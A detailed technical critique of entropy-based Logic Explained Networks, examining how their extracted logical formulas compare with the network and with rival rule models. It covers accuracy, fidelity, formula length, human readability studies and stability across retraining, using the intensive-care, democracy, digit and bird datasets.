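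Accuracy and F1 agree when the classes are equally large and the errors fall evenly on both. If each class has n members and the model classifies a share a of each correctly, then TP = an and FP = FN = (1 − a)n, which gives F1 = a. The digits come close to this, since about half of them are even, so the comparison is roughly valid there. The formulas make about twice as many errors on them as the network, 0.38% instead of 0.19%. On V-Dem, the gap of 4.6 points could be a real loss, an effect of unequal classes, or both. The network's F1 scores would allow a direct comparison on all four datasets.

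### Why formulas seem to do better on the birds

The network has to choose one of 200 species for each photograph, but each formula has the simpler task of separating one species from the rest. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics* describes the library function that tests a formula. The function takes one formula, one target class and a table of labels with a separate yes/no column for every class. If a photograph satisfies the formulas for its own species and another, the function records a correct answer for the first and an error for the second, without choosing between them.

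Suppose there are 100 photographs of each species, and every formula has a precision and a recall of 95.24%. Each formula then misses 4.76 photographs of its own species and wrongly accepts 4.76 others. Over 200 species, that makes 952 misses and 952 wrong acceptances among 20,000 photographs. If the wrong acceptances all fall on photographs that the right formula missed, then 95.2% of the photographs satisfy the right formula and no other. If each falls on a different photograph that the right formula accepted, that share drops to 90.5%. The network's accuracy of 92.95% lies between these values, so the formulas, used together as a classifier, could be better or worse than the network.

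The result also depends on how F1 is calculated. Some software averages the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no". For a species this rare, the F1 for "no" is close to 100% for any formula that seldom accepts a photograph. An average of 95.24% would then mean an F1 of only about 90.5% for "yes", and the same reasoning would put the share of photographs with a single correct answer between 81% and 90.5%. The paper's description, an average of the F1 scores of the class formulas, fits either calculation.

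A real improvement in accuracy is also possible, because the validation step can remove patterns that the network accepts by mistake. But rounding the scores and discarding weak concepts usually reduce accuracy.

Barbiero and colleagues scored their formulas and the other rules with F1, so comparing them doesn't mix measures. They describe their formulas as better than those of the ψ networks and almost as accurate as the rules from decision trees and rule lists. The lead over readable models in the first table therefore comes from the network. A user who keeps only the formulas loses most of that lead but gets shorter rules.

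### How much does rounding cost?

In every extracted formula, each concept is either present or absent. Vemuri and colleagues trained the same concept bottleneck model with graded concept scores and with rounded ones, which gives a rough measure of how much this restriction can reduce accuracy. They report that the training settings were otherwise identical.

| Concept scores given to a linear head | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (CIFAR-100) |
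|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, between 0 and 1 | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |

Rounding lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on the birds, 5.8 on the animals and 8.0 on the objects, even though the head could adapt to rounded scores during training. In an entropy-based network, this loss affects only the formulas, which can't adapt to rounding because the network learned from graded scores.

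The loss for LEN formulas could still be smaller than these figures. A DNF formula over a few selected attributes is a different model from a linear head over 312 rounded ones, and the extraction can leave out patterns that rounding has made unreliable. Graded scores can also carry information beyond the named concept. A score of 0.7 for a black wing may reflect a shade or texture typical of one species, which a head can use to identify the bird. Rounding removes this information, so some of the lost accuracy never came from the named concepts.

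## Does the formula agree with the network?

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a formula and its network give the same answer, so it does not depend on the true labels. If a network wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the formula for death is true of that patient, the two agree and fidelity rises.

Fidelity also limits how much accuracy a user can lose by replacing the network with its formula. When two yes/no classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ only on inputs where they disagree. If they disagree on 9% of inputs, the formula can be at most nine percentage points less accurate than the network.

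Barbiero and colleagues measured fidelity for the entropy-based network and for the ψ network.

| Dataset | Fidelity, entropy-based network | Fidelity, ψ network |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (intensive care) | 79.11% | 51.63% |
| V-Dem (democracies) | 90.90% | 69.67% |
| MNIST (even or odd) | 99.63% | 65.68% |
| CUB (birds) | 99.86% | 77.34% |

The entropy-based network and its formulas disagree on about one in five intensive-care records in MIMIC-II, one in eleven samples in V-Dem and one in 270 digits in MNIST. The formulas could therefore be up to 21 percentage points less accurate than the network on MIMIC-II, but at most 0.4 points less on MNIST.

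The ψ network does much worse. It classifies 99.79% of the digit images correctly, but its formulas disagree with it about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well its formula describes it. Rounding at every hidden neuron can let small errors build up from layer to layer.

### Where the disagreements come from

The extracted formula can disagree with the network when the extraction omits weak concepts, rounds scores, drops minterms, or treats unseen patterns as false. A very small network is enough to demonstrate the first two causes.

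Take an invented class and a head with a single unit, so that each concept has one weight and its norm is the size of that weight. The weights are 4 for a yellow forehead (c₁) and −3.36 for a white belly (c₂), the constant is −3, and the temperature is 0.7. The norms differ by 0.64, which gives the belly a relevance of exp(−0.64/0.7), or 0.40. That is below the cut of 0.5, so the formula for the class can mention only the forehead. But the network still receives the belly's score at 40% of its strength and computes

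z = 4c₁ − (3.36 × 0.40)c₂ − 3 = 4c₁ − 1.34c₂ − 3,

answering yes when z is positive.

| Forehead c₁ | Belly c₂ | z | Network | Formula: yellow forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −0.34 | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | −3.00 | no | no |

In the second row, the concept scores are perfectly clear, but the formula still misdescribes the network. The network has learned "yellow forehead and no white belly", and the cut has removed "no white belly" from the formula. If one in five of the yellow-foreheaded birds has a white belly, the formula is wrong about the network's output on those birds. Lowering the cut to 0.3 would restore the missing literal but make the formulas for other classes longer.

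A μ network, which loses its weak concepts altogether, would accept the white-bellied bird just as its formula does.

The mismatch in the third row comes from rounding. For a bird without a white belly, this network outputs yes only when the forehead scores above 0.75, but the extraction rounds every score of 0.5 or more up to 1. The formula and the network therefore disagree on every such bird with a forehead score between those values. Restoring the belly to the formula would not fix this.

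Dropping minterms makes a formula too narrow, whether the validation step removes them or a limit on their number excludes them. Suppose the photographs a network accepts as one species fall into five patterns, with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. With PyTorch Explain's default limit of three minterms, the best possible formula misses a fifth of those photographs. Anthony and colleagues later changed how the extraction chooses minterms, partly to raise fidelity.

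Unseen patterns, which count as false, have the same effect. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 47 training photographs per bird species. A pattern that occurs in one of every 50 photographs of a species has a 39% chance (0.98⁴⁷) of being absent from all 47. One such pattern hardly matters, but noisy concept scores can produce many rare patterns, which together may cover a noticeable share of new photographs.

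Barbiero and colleagues give one fidelity figure per dataset, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. Fidelity is lowest on MIMIC-II, where rounding should matter least because each concept, such as "high age", is either true or false of a patient. Unseen patterns are also an unlikely cause there if the truth tables cover only the few concepts in the published formulas, since a table over three concepts has only eight rows. The remaining candidates are omitted concepts and dropped minterms. Survival in intensive care plausibly depends a little on many measurements, and a network can combine weak evidence from dozens of them that a formula of three to five literals leaves out.

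On the digits and birds, an image encoder produces the concept scores, and rounding them could substantially reduce the formulas' agreement with the network. The high fidelity on the digits suggests that most of the scores there are already close to 0 or 1. If an encoder produced more scores near 0.5, the formulas would match the network less often, even with the same label head.

### Held-out data are not out-of-distribution data

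Barbiero and colleagues call these results "out-of-distribution" fidelity. That phrase normally refers to data of a different kind from the training data, such as records from another hospital or drawings instead of photographs. Their test data were held-out folds of the same four datasets, so the figures measure ordinary generalisation, for example to new patients from the same database.

A formula and a network can disagree on unfamiliar data. The network computes an answer for any set of scores, including combinations absent from its training data, while a formula built from observed patterns rejects new ones by default. Fidelity could therefore fall below 79% at a hospital that treats unusual combinations of illnesses, even with the same network and formula.

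Data from the same source can also hide that the formula and the network rely on different concepts. Suppose no yellow-foreheaded bird in the collection has a white belly. The formula "yellow forehead" then agrees with the small network above on every clear photograph, although the network also responds to the belly. A user might discover this by correcting a concept score by hand. Raising the belly's score from 0 to 1 would change the network's answer, and the formula would not explain why. Fidelity compares answers only on the test set, so a high value is weaker evidence about edited inputs.

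### How impressive is 99.86% on the birds?

A rare class can inflate fidelity just as it inflates accuracy. If a network picks one of 200 equally common species for each photograph, a formula that is always false agrees with it on 99.5% of them. The reported fidelity of 99.86% is only 0.36 points higher.

The importance of that margin depends on how the 200 formulas were scored. Suppose there are 20,000 photographs, 100 of each species, and fidelity is the average agreement between each formula and the network's yes/no answer for its species. Then 99.86% fidelity means an average of 28 disagreements per species. The network assigns about 100 photographs to each species, so if the disagreements fall equally on both sides, the formula accepts 86 of those 100 and another 14 that the network put elsewhere. Few readers would infer those errors from "99.86%", though the formula still does far better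 than one that is always false, which would disagree with the network about all 100.

Fidelity could instead be the share of photographs for which the whole set of formulas gives the same species as the network. The formulas would then differ from the network on only 28 of the 20,000 photographs.

PyTorch Explain lists no function for fidelity, but its function for testing formulas handles one class at a time, which is consistent with the per-species average. The experiment code would give a definite answer, but the other published results for the birds can also be used to check this for consistency.

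If the formulas agreed almost perfectly with the network, they would repeat almost all of its mistakes, and their F1 scores would almost match the network's. A network with an accuracy of 92.95% on equally common species has an average F1 of about 93% if the software scores only the "yes" answers, or about 96.5% if it averages the scores for "yes" and "no". The reported F1 of the formulas is 95.24%, more than a point away from both. Twenty-eight photographs could produce such a gap only if each satisfied dozens of formulas at once.

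The per-species average fits better. The network gives about 14 wrong yes/no answers per species, rejecting seven photographs of the species and accepting seven photographs of other species. If the F1 of 95.24% averages "yes" and "no", and the formulas accept about as many photographs as each species has, they give about 19 wrong answers per species. When the network and the formulas disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on at most 14 + 19 = 33 photographs per species. The reported figure corresponds to 28, which is within that limit. If the F1 counts only "yes" answers, the limit is about 24, and 28 is slightly too many.

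So 99.86% is most likely an average over yes/no answers, and the accuracy of the formula and the network alone guarantees at least 99.83% agreement. On this reading, the two share only two or three wrong answers per species. The formulas identify the birds well but reproduce few of the network's mistakes, so someone who wants to know why the network confuses two species of sparrow would learn little from them. These calculations are approximate because they use averages over five runs and assume that all species are equally common.

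On this reading, the ψ network's 77.34% looks oddly low, because formulas that reject everything would score 22 points higher. It could still occur if the formulas for about 45 of the 200 species accept nearly every photograph, or if the software gave a score of zero to species with no extracted formula.

The digits are a fairer test. About half of them are even, so a constant formula would agree with the network only about half the time, and 99.63% agreement is a strong result. The same arithmetic as for the birds gives a different result for the errors. The network is wrong on 0.19% of the images, the formulas are wrong on about 0.38%, and they disagree on 0.37%. Both must therefore be wrong on about 0.10%, so the formulas repeat roughly half of the network's mistakes. That makes sense if many of those mistakes come from the encoder. When it confidently mistakes a four for a nine, the network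 and the formula both receive the wrong digit and answer "odd".

Imbalance may be a serious problem for the intensive-care result. In the invented table of 100 patients used earlier to compare accuracy with F1, the model predicted recovery for 81. A formula that always predicted recovery would agree with that model 81% of the time, slightly more than the 79.11% Barbiero and colleagues measured for their formulas. Whether it would also beat their formulas on the real data depends on how often the real network predicts recovery. A fidelity figure is hard to judge without the score of the best constant answer.

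### Two formulas and one patient

The pair of intensive-care formulas from earlier allows a more direct check. The formula for recovery is

recovers ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy,

and the formula for the opposite outcome is

does not recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal first-day fluid).

Exactly one of the two formulas should be true of each patient, but some patients satisfy both and others satisfy neither. The table shows both formulas applied to four invented patients.

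| Patient | Recovery formula | Non-recovery formula |
|---|---|---|
| A: high age, abnormal fluid, none of the three illnesses | true | true |
| B: liver disease only, not of high age | false | false |
| C: malignancy | false | true |
| D: none of the three illnesses, not of high age | true | false |

The five concepts have 32 possible patterns. One, patient A's, satisfies both formulas, nine satisfy neither, and the remaining 22 satisfy exactly one. These counts don't measure how many real patients are affected, because some patterns are much more common than others.

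The network does not have this problem, because it gives each patient a score for both outcomes and can predict the one with the higher score. For each of patients A and B, one of the two formulas must therefore contradict the network, whichever outcome it predicts. A reader can see this without medical knowledge or access to the network.

Each patient who satisfies both formulas or neither produces one agreement with the network and one disagreement. If the fidelity of 79.11% is a plain average over the two formulas, 20.89% of their answers are disagreements, so at most twice that share of patients, or 42%, can be of this kind. The real share may be much lower, since both formulas can also disagree with the network about the same patient.

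For a yes/no task, a user can avoid contradictions by keeping one formula and negating it for the other class, but the predictions then depend on which formula is kept. The recovery formula alone predicts that patient A recovers and patient B does not, while the non-recovery formula alone predicts the reverse. Either formula may match the network's prediction for a given patient, and neither contains the information needed to tell which one does.

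### Is the explanation built into the network?

Barbiero and colleagues call their method explainable by design, and they write on the front page of their software library that LENs explain their predictions "without the need for a post-hoc explainer", meaning a separate tool applied to a finished model. The explanation can still differ from the classifier, as it does on the intensive-care records, where its fidelity is 79%.

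The description is right in a narrower sense. The extraction chooses concepts using the same relevances that the network uses to scale its inputs, rather than training a second model to imitate the network. A concept with a relevance near zero therefore has almost no influence on the network, whereas an outside tool that could only query the network would have to estimate which concepts mattered. Training also favours networks that are easy to summarise. All of this makes a faithful formula more likely, but a separate procedure still produces the formula by rounding, selecting and discarding.

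Other descriptions of LENs put more weight on that procedure. Vemuri and colleagues class LENs as post-hoc analysis because they build a truth table of binarised concepts from a fully trained model, and add that the method is not intended for end-to-end predictions based on logic. *Neuro Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* defines post-hoc techniques as those that produce explanations after training, and treats their results as approximations. It describes LENs as able to serve either as an interpretable model or as an explainer trained to mimic another model. By its own definition, though, even a LEN used as an interpretable model gives a post-hoc explanation, because the extraction happens after training.

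The label matters less than what a user may conclude from a formula. A decision tree's rules determine its predictions, but a doctor who reads an entropy-based network's formula for recovery still does not know whether the network predicts recovery for a particular patient.

One remedy is for software to run both and display the formula only when it agrees with the network's prediction, which is practical because a formula takes almost no time to evaluate. Doctors would then never see an explanation that contradicts the prediction. But on MIMIC-II, about a fifth of the network's answers would come without an explanation, and these may well include the unusual patients whose predictions most need explaining. Agreement on the answer also does not prove that the formula gives the network's reasons, as the bird with the white belly showed.

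A stronger reply is that a user can discard the network and deploy the formulas, so their fidelity to the network no longer matters. Barbiero and colleagues make two points that support this reply in their paper on the software library. They list as an advantage of logical explanations that anyone can measure how well a formula does on a test set, and they describe the extraction as a way of distilling knowledge from a network.

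This works, but the network's accuracy is then no longer evidence for the method, and the main argument for the method is that its rules are shorter. The user also needs a policy for patients like A and B, and any test of the formulas' accuracy has to include that policy.

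## How long are the formulas, and what does their length measure?

A user might discard the network and keep its formulas mainly because the formulas are short. Barbiero and colleagues call their measure of length complexity. They write each formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) and count its terms, assuming that longer formulas are harder for people to interpret.

Complexity is the total number of literals in a formula, counting a concept each time it appears. The paper calls these "terms", which is ambiguous because logicians often use that word for each AND in a DNF formula. The paper's text also refers to the terms of the whole formula, while the caption of its results table refers to the terms in each minterm. The formula for even digits shows that the count includes every literal, because it has five ANDs of ten literals each and the table reports 50, rather than 5 for the ANDs or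 10 for the literals in each AND.

### Shorter than the alternatives

The table shows the average complexity of the rules from each method. The figures for the μ and ReLU networks come from Ciravegna and colleagues. Both papers report the same complexities for the trees, rule lists and ψ networks, so the two sets of results are easier to combine.

| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
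| Entropy-based network | 3.50 | 3.10 | 50.00 | 3.74 |
| Decision tree | 66.60 | 30.20 | 47.50 | 45.92 |
| Bayesian rule list | 57.70 | 145.70 | 1,352.30 | 8.87 |
| ψ network | 20.60 | 5.40 | 96.90 | 15.96 |
| μ network | 15.80 | 9.10 | 80.50 | 14.65 |
| ReLU network | 39.50 | 18.40 | 73.30 | 60.57 |

The entropy-based network has the shortest formulas on every task except the digits. On the intensive-care records, the tree's rules are 19 times as long.

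Part of this gap comes from the way the other rules were converted. The published tree rule for recovery begins with two ANDs of five conditions each. They differ only in that one requires a normal amount of first-day fluid and the other requires the opposite. Quine–McCluskey would merge them, reducing ten literals to four. If the whole rule shrank by the same proportion, the tree's complexity on MIMIC-II would fall from 67 to about 27, still far above 3.5.

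DNF lengthens rule lists even more. Suppose a list has four rules with two conditions each, and only the last rule assigns the class. That rule applies only if the first three have failed. A rule with two conditions can fail in two ways, so the three failures can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The DNF formula needs an AND of five literals for each combination, or 40 literals in total, while the list contains only eight conditions.

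Still, anyone reading a rule list has to check that no earlier rule applies. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates used several kinds of rule model to make predictions, and they were least accurate with an ordered "else-if" list. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an earlier comparison with a similar result, in which people interpreted separate if–then rules faster and more accurately than ordered lists. Counting only the conditions as printed would therefore understate this difficulty, although the literal count of 1,352 exaggerates it.

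Barbiero and colleagues also claim that their formulas are always among the "non-dominated" solutions, meaning no competitor's rules are both shorter and more accurate. Their own tables contradict this for the digits, where the tree's rules have 47.5 literals and an F1 score of 99.74%, against 50 literals and 99.62% for the entropy-based network. The tree's rules are hardly easier to read, though. One requires the score for "nine" to be below 0.0000197, and this condition counts as a single literal, just as "not nine" does.

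On MIMIC-II, the μ network's formulas are longer than the entropy-based network's, with 15.8 literals against 3.5, and they describe the classifier better. They agree with their own network on 88.4% of cases, against 79.1% for the entropy-based network's formulas, and their F1 score is 71.8% against 66.9%. On V-Dem and the bird dataset, the entropy-based network's formulas are both shorter and more accurate.

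### Fifty literals for "even"

The formula for even digits is long because the extraction treats digit combinations missing from the data as false. If it could treat them as either true or false, the formula would shrink to "zero or two or four or six or eight", which has five literals and the same truth value for every one-digit image.

Ciravegna and colleagues list another five-literal version, from a μ network: not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine. The extraction can produce this version without any special treatment of impossible patterns if the network drops the five even digits. Every even image then has the same pattern, with all five remaining concepts absent, so one minterm of five literals covers them all. The formula for "odd" would still need five minterms of five literals each, so the average over the two classes would be 15 literals. Dropping half the concepts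 would therefore remove most of the excess length, but the entropy-based network did not drop them.

The researchers chose the μ network's rule from among the best ones, and it is not typical. The μ network's formulas average 80.5 literals on this task. An AND over ten concepts has at most ten literals, so the average formula must contain more than eight ANDs. The encoder probably produced some patterns other than the ten clean ones, and the extraction kept them.

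The different versions of "even" disagree only when the encoder detects no digit or several digits at once. The rule in the last column, which Barbiero and colleagues describe as logically correct, joins the even digits with exclusive OR.

| Digits detected | Extracted formula | Any even digit | No odd digit | XOR of even digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One even digit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One odd digit | no | no | no | no |
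| None | no | no | yes | no |
| Four and nine | no | yes | no | yes |
| Zero and six | no | yes | yes | no |
| Zero, two and four | no | yes | yes | yes |

A procedure that left the impossible patterns unconstrained could produce either of the two middle versions, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

Barbiero and colleagues say that only their method produces a formula that matches the correct rule. But the μ network's rule matches the correct rule equally well on all ten possible inputs. XOR is also a strange choice of standard for a measure based on DNF. Of the 32 patterns of five concepts, 16 have an odd number of concepts present, and no two of these differ in just one place, so none of their minterms can merge. The "correct" rule therefore has 16 × 5 = 80 literals in DNF, 30 more than the extracted formula.

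With the XOR sign it has only five, but a reader has to know how a chain of XORs works. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022), which studies explanation as a problem in logic, warns that short expressions can be hard to parse.

### Does λ control the length?

In principle, a larger λ should give shorter formulas. Barbiero and colleagues tested this on V-Dem with four values of λ and three temperatures, training five networks for each combination. The table gives the average complexity.

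| Temperature | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 4 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| τ = 5 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| τ = 6 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

Formula length shows no clear trend as λ increases. At τ = 4, the formulas get longer as λ rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but at τ = 6 they get shorter. Averaged over the temperatures, complexity is 2.50, 2.27, 2.72 and 2.04 in order of increasing λ. The standard errors of the individual results range from 0.16 to 0.92, so chance could explain most of these differences. Model accuracy also changes little, staying between 94.05% and 94.86%.

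Repeating the experiment changes the complexity about as much as changing the settings does. The main V-Dem result has a complexity of 3.10 at τ = 5 and λ = 0.00001, but the grid lists 1.60 for the same settings. That difference of 1.50 is nearly as large as the grid's whole range, 1.70.

Within this range, then, a user cannot choose a formula's length by adjusting λ. The optimiser may be one reason. Barbiero and colleagues used a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Once the prediction error contributes no gradient to a weight, multiplying the penalty by 1,000 hardly changes how far the weight moves at each step. The later stages of extraction also affect length, because they drop minterms and simplify those that remain.

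On V-Dem, λ can't shorten the formulas much, because formulas with two or three literals already classify the countries well and no formula can have fewer than one. The largest λ gave short formulas at all three temperatures without clearly reducing accuracy, so the grid probably doesn't include a penalty strong enough to do so. The digits would be a more informative test, since λ was only 0.0000001 there and the network kept all ten concepts.

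### Where the limit of nine comes from

Barbiero and colleagues draw a line at about nine terms on their plot of complexity against error and label it the maximum that laypeople can handle. They cite research on working memory, including George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", a range that ends at nine. They also cite a paper by Nelson Cowan with "the magical number 4" in its title, so the same references could support a much lower line.

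Miller's limit also applies to chunks, which can hold a lot of information. Someone who recognises the agencies in the letters CIAFBINSA has three items to remember instead of nine. Similarly, a reader who notices the pattern in the 50-literal formula can remember it as "exactly one digit, and it is even". A printed formula also stays in view, so the reader can check one literal at a time without holding the rest in memory, and can stop at the first false one in an AND.

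The line is therefore a rough guess. The average bird formula is well below it, but individual formulas can exceed it. The formula for the least flycatcher, for example, has ten literals, eight of them negated.

### What readers find difficult

Experiments suggest that longer rules mainly slow readers down. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed people rules about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact would change its correctness. The analysis covered 367 of the 900 people recruited, because most of the others failed the practice questions.

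| Change to the rules | Extra time, medical version | Extra time, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Intermediate concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

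These times don't directly show how much time each literal adds. The researchers lengthened the recommendations and not the conditions, because pilot participants could skim the conditions for relevant words. In a class formula, all of the length is in the conditions. The result for new concepts may matter more. Each literal in a three-literal V-Dem formula is an index that summarises more detailed indicators, and a reader who doesn't know the index has to learn what it means. The index still counts as one literal in the complexity measure, the same as "black bill".

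Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when an intermediate concept was written out inside a rule than when it had its own name and definition. Breaking a long formula into named parts may therefore make it slower to use, even if each part is short. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report by the same researchers, argues that experiments should determine how long an explanation can be.

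Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested logical formulas more directly. They gave 25 people 60 questions each about software agents that drove a car, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Each question showed a situation and a formula for when the agent takes a certain action, and the participant decided whether the formula was true. Participants were right 92.6% of the time. They took longer and were less confident with larger formulas, but they were no less accurate. DNF was no easier than the other forms, although many researchers choose it because they consider it readable.

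Negation caused more trouble. When Booth and colleagues asked which logical connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of". Formulas that negated whole groups of conditions also affected accuracy, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.046). DNF negates only single concepts, but software that turns formulas into sentences could easily introduce the difficult wording, for instance by turning the recovery formula for intensive care into "none of liver disease, stroke and malignancy". In the first twelve published bird formulas, 17 of the 42 literals are negated, and the complexity score counts them the same as the other 25.

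The μ network's rule for even digits has few literals, but all of them are negated. In the 50-literal version, every AND mentions every concept. Booth and colleagues planned to test formulas of this form but dropped them because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with anything so long.

A literal count also combines several properties that could affect readers differently. *Visualizing Rule Sets* lists the number of attributes, the number of rules, the overlap between rules and the length of the longest rule, and notes that nobody had fully investigated their effects. The formula for even digits has ten attributes, five rules, no overlap and a longest rule of ten conditions. A formula with 50 unrelated conditions would have the same literal count but be much harder to learn.

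A rule that is easy to apply is not necessarily convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make in applying a rule, from plausibility, which is how willing people are to accept it as an explanation. They collected about 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people and found no general preference for shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas, people preferred longer ones. A V-Dem formula that reduces electoral democracy to one or two indices would be easy to apply, but a political scientist might reject it as an account of democracy.

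Barbiero and colleagues did not test their formulas on readers, although a later survey did so for LENp, a version of the method for text. Their complexity figures show that the formulas are short, and the experiments on other rules suggest that shorter formulas save readers time. No one has tested whether doctors or birdwatchers make fewer mistakes with a formula of four literals than with one of fifteen.

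## Do the formulas describe the domain, and would retraining find them again?

Readers can safely treat a short formula as a fact about birds or patients only if a second training run would produce much the same formula and the concept names match what the network detects.

### How stable are the formulas?

Barbiero and colleagues trained each model five times, once per cross-validation fold, and measured how often the same concepts recurred in the formulas. They call this consistency. PyTorch Explain defines it as the share of formulas that contain a given concept, averaged over all concepts that appear in at least one formula.

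Suppose five runs each produce a formula for the yellow-headed blackbird. All five formulas include a black primary colour, three also include a yellow forehead, and the other two include a yellow crown. Consistency is then (100% + 60% + 40%)/3, or 67%. The average covers only concepts that appear in at least one of the five formulas, so the score cannot fall below 20%.

The table gives the published scores. Those for the μ and ReLU networks come from Ciravegna and colleagues.

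| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 28.75% | 46.25% | 100% | 35.52% |
| Decision tree | 40.49% | 72.00% | 41.67% | 21.47% |
| Bayesian rule list | 30.48% | 73.33% | 100% | 42.86% |
| ψ network | 27.62% | 38.00% | 96.00% | 41.43% |
| μ network | 71.43% | 41.67% | 100% | 76.92% |
| ReLU network | 53.75% | 64.62% | 100% | 44.17% |

Barbiero and colleagues describe their entropy-based network as close behind the rule lists, the most consistent method in their comparison. Averaged over the four datasets, the network scores 53% for consistency and the rule lists 62%. But the formulas for the digits use all ten concepts, so the choice of concepts cannot vary between runs. Without the digits, the network averages 37%, behind the rule lists at 49% and the decision trees at 45%.

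The consistency score also gives a rough count of the different concepts that appear across runs. If each formula contains m concepts and the five formulas together contain D different ones, consistency equals m/D. The average bird formula has 3.74 literals, so the five formulas for a species contain about ten or eleven different concepts in total. For the intensive-care records, the same calculation gives about twelve, with three or four in each formula.

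Longer formulas overlap more by chance, but only slightly. Choosing concepts at random from the 108 bird attributes would give a consistency of about 21% for formulas as long as the entropy-based network's and 26% for formulas as long as the μ network's. The μ network's 77% consistency on the birds is therefore a real advantage.

Consistency counts concepts, so it does not measure how a formula combines them or whether it negates them. Ciravegna and colleagues give two μ-network formulas for death in intensive care. One requires a stroke, high age and no atrial fibrillation, which is an irregular heartbeat. The other, from a network trained to imitate a black-box classifier on the same records, requires a stroke and atrial fibrillation. A doctor would draw opposite lessons about atrial fibrillation from these formulas, but it would count as a match in a tally of shared concepts.

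### Why equally accurate runs choose different concepts

Suppose every bird in the data with a yellow forehead also has a yellow crown, and the encoder gives the two concepts identical scores. A label head can then make the same predictions using the forehead, the crown or a mixture of both, so minimizing prediction error doesn't favor any of these options.

The entropy penalty does force a choice between the two concepts, because it widens any difference between their shares. The random starting weights can decide which concept remains, so another run may keep the other one. If each is equally likely to remain, the chance that all five runs keep the same concept is only 1 in 16. Otherwise both concepts appear across the runs, and their frequencies add up to 100%, so they average 50%. Accuracy and fidelity are the same in every run.

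An L1 penalty is the same whether two duplicate concepts have weights of 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. A μ network can therefore keep both concepts, which makes its formula longer but easier to reproduce. That may be why its bird formulas are about four times as long as the entropy-based network's and twice as consistent. This can't be the full explanation, because on V-Dem the μ network's formulas are longer but slightly less consistent.

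Ciravegna and colleagues trained LENs to sort digit images into two groups without labels, using twelve concepts (the ten digits, "even" and "odd"). These concepts are redundant, so many different formulas describe the same group. Consistency was 35% for the μ network and 45% for the ReLU network, although both score 100% when they learn parity from labels and only the ten digits. The ψ network used just "even" and "odd" and scored 100%. Some of the variation came from runs that found different groups, since the μ and ReLU networks' groups matched the even and odd digits only 95% and 97% of the time on average.

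The training data also change from run to run: any two of the five training sets share about three quarters of their samples. Ciravegna and colleagues suspect that consistency is higher when each fold represents the whole dataset well. Retraining on identical data might therefore give more consistent formulas than the table shows.

Some concept-based models are more stable than this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two concept bottleneck models with linear heads and different random seeds, using only 22 of the bird concepts. For each species, the two models' lists of the five most heavily weighted concepts shared 4.45 concepts on average, compared with about 1.1 for random lists. With 22 concepts, there are fewer near-duplicates to choose between. Training a linear head is also a convex problem, so different starting weights lead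 towards the same solution.

The V-Dem formulas can be checked against a known definition, because V-Dem's researchers calculate electoral democracy from five other indices: freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections, elected officials and the right to vote. The entropy-based network's formula for an electoral democracy requires two of these, clean elections and elected officials, plus participation in civil society, which is not a component. A μ-network formula contains four of the five, plus equality before the law. These indices tend to rise and fall together, so a formula can classify countries well without recovering the definition.

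A concept missing from one formula may therefore still matter. To find out which concepts are related to a class, a user can train several networks and look at all their formulas together.

### A bird formula is an identification key

Barbiero and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in cleaning the bird labels by majority vote within each species, and kept only attributes present in at least ten species. Because each species has a single set of labels, a formula only needs a combination of attributes that none of the other 199 species has.

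| Species | Extracted formula |
|---|---|
| Black-billed cuckoo | grey legs ∧ brown crown |
| Yellow-billed cuckoo | perching shape ∧ solid tail pattern ∧ white primary colour ∧ ¬black bill |
| Red-eyed vireo | buff upperparts ∧ grey forehead |
| White-throated sparrow | yellow forehead ∧ brown primary colour |

The black-billed cuckoo's formula doesn't include its bill, and the red-eyed vireo's doesn't include its eyes. These formulas describe the birds poorly, but they can still be good entries in an identification key, a guide that separates species by a few questions, and sometimes two questions are enough. For example, if a tenth of the 200 species have grey legs, a tenth have a brown crown, and the two traits are independent, only about two species have both.

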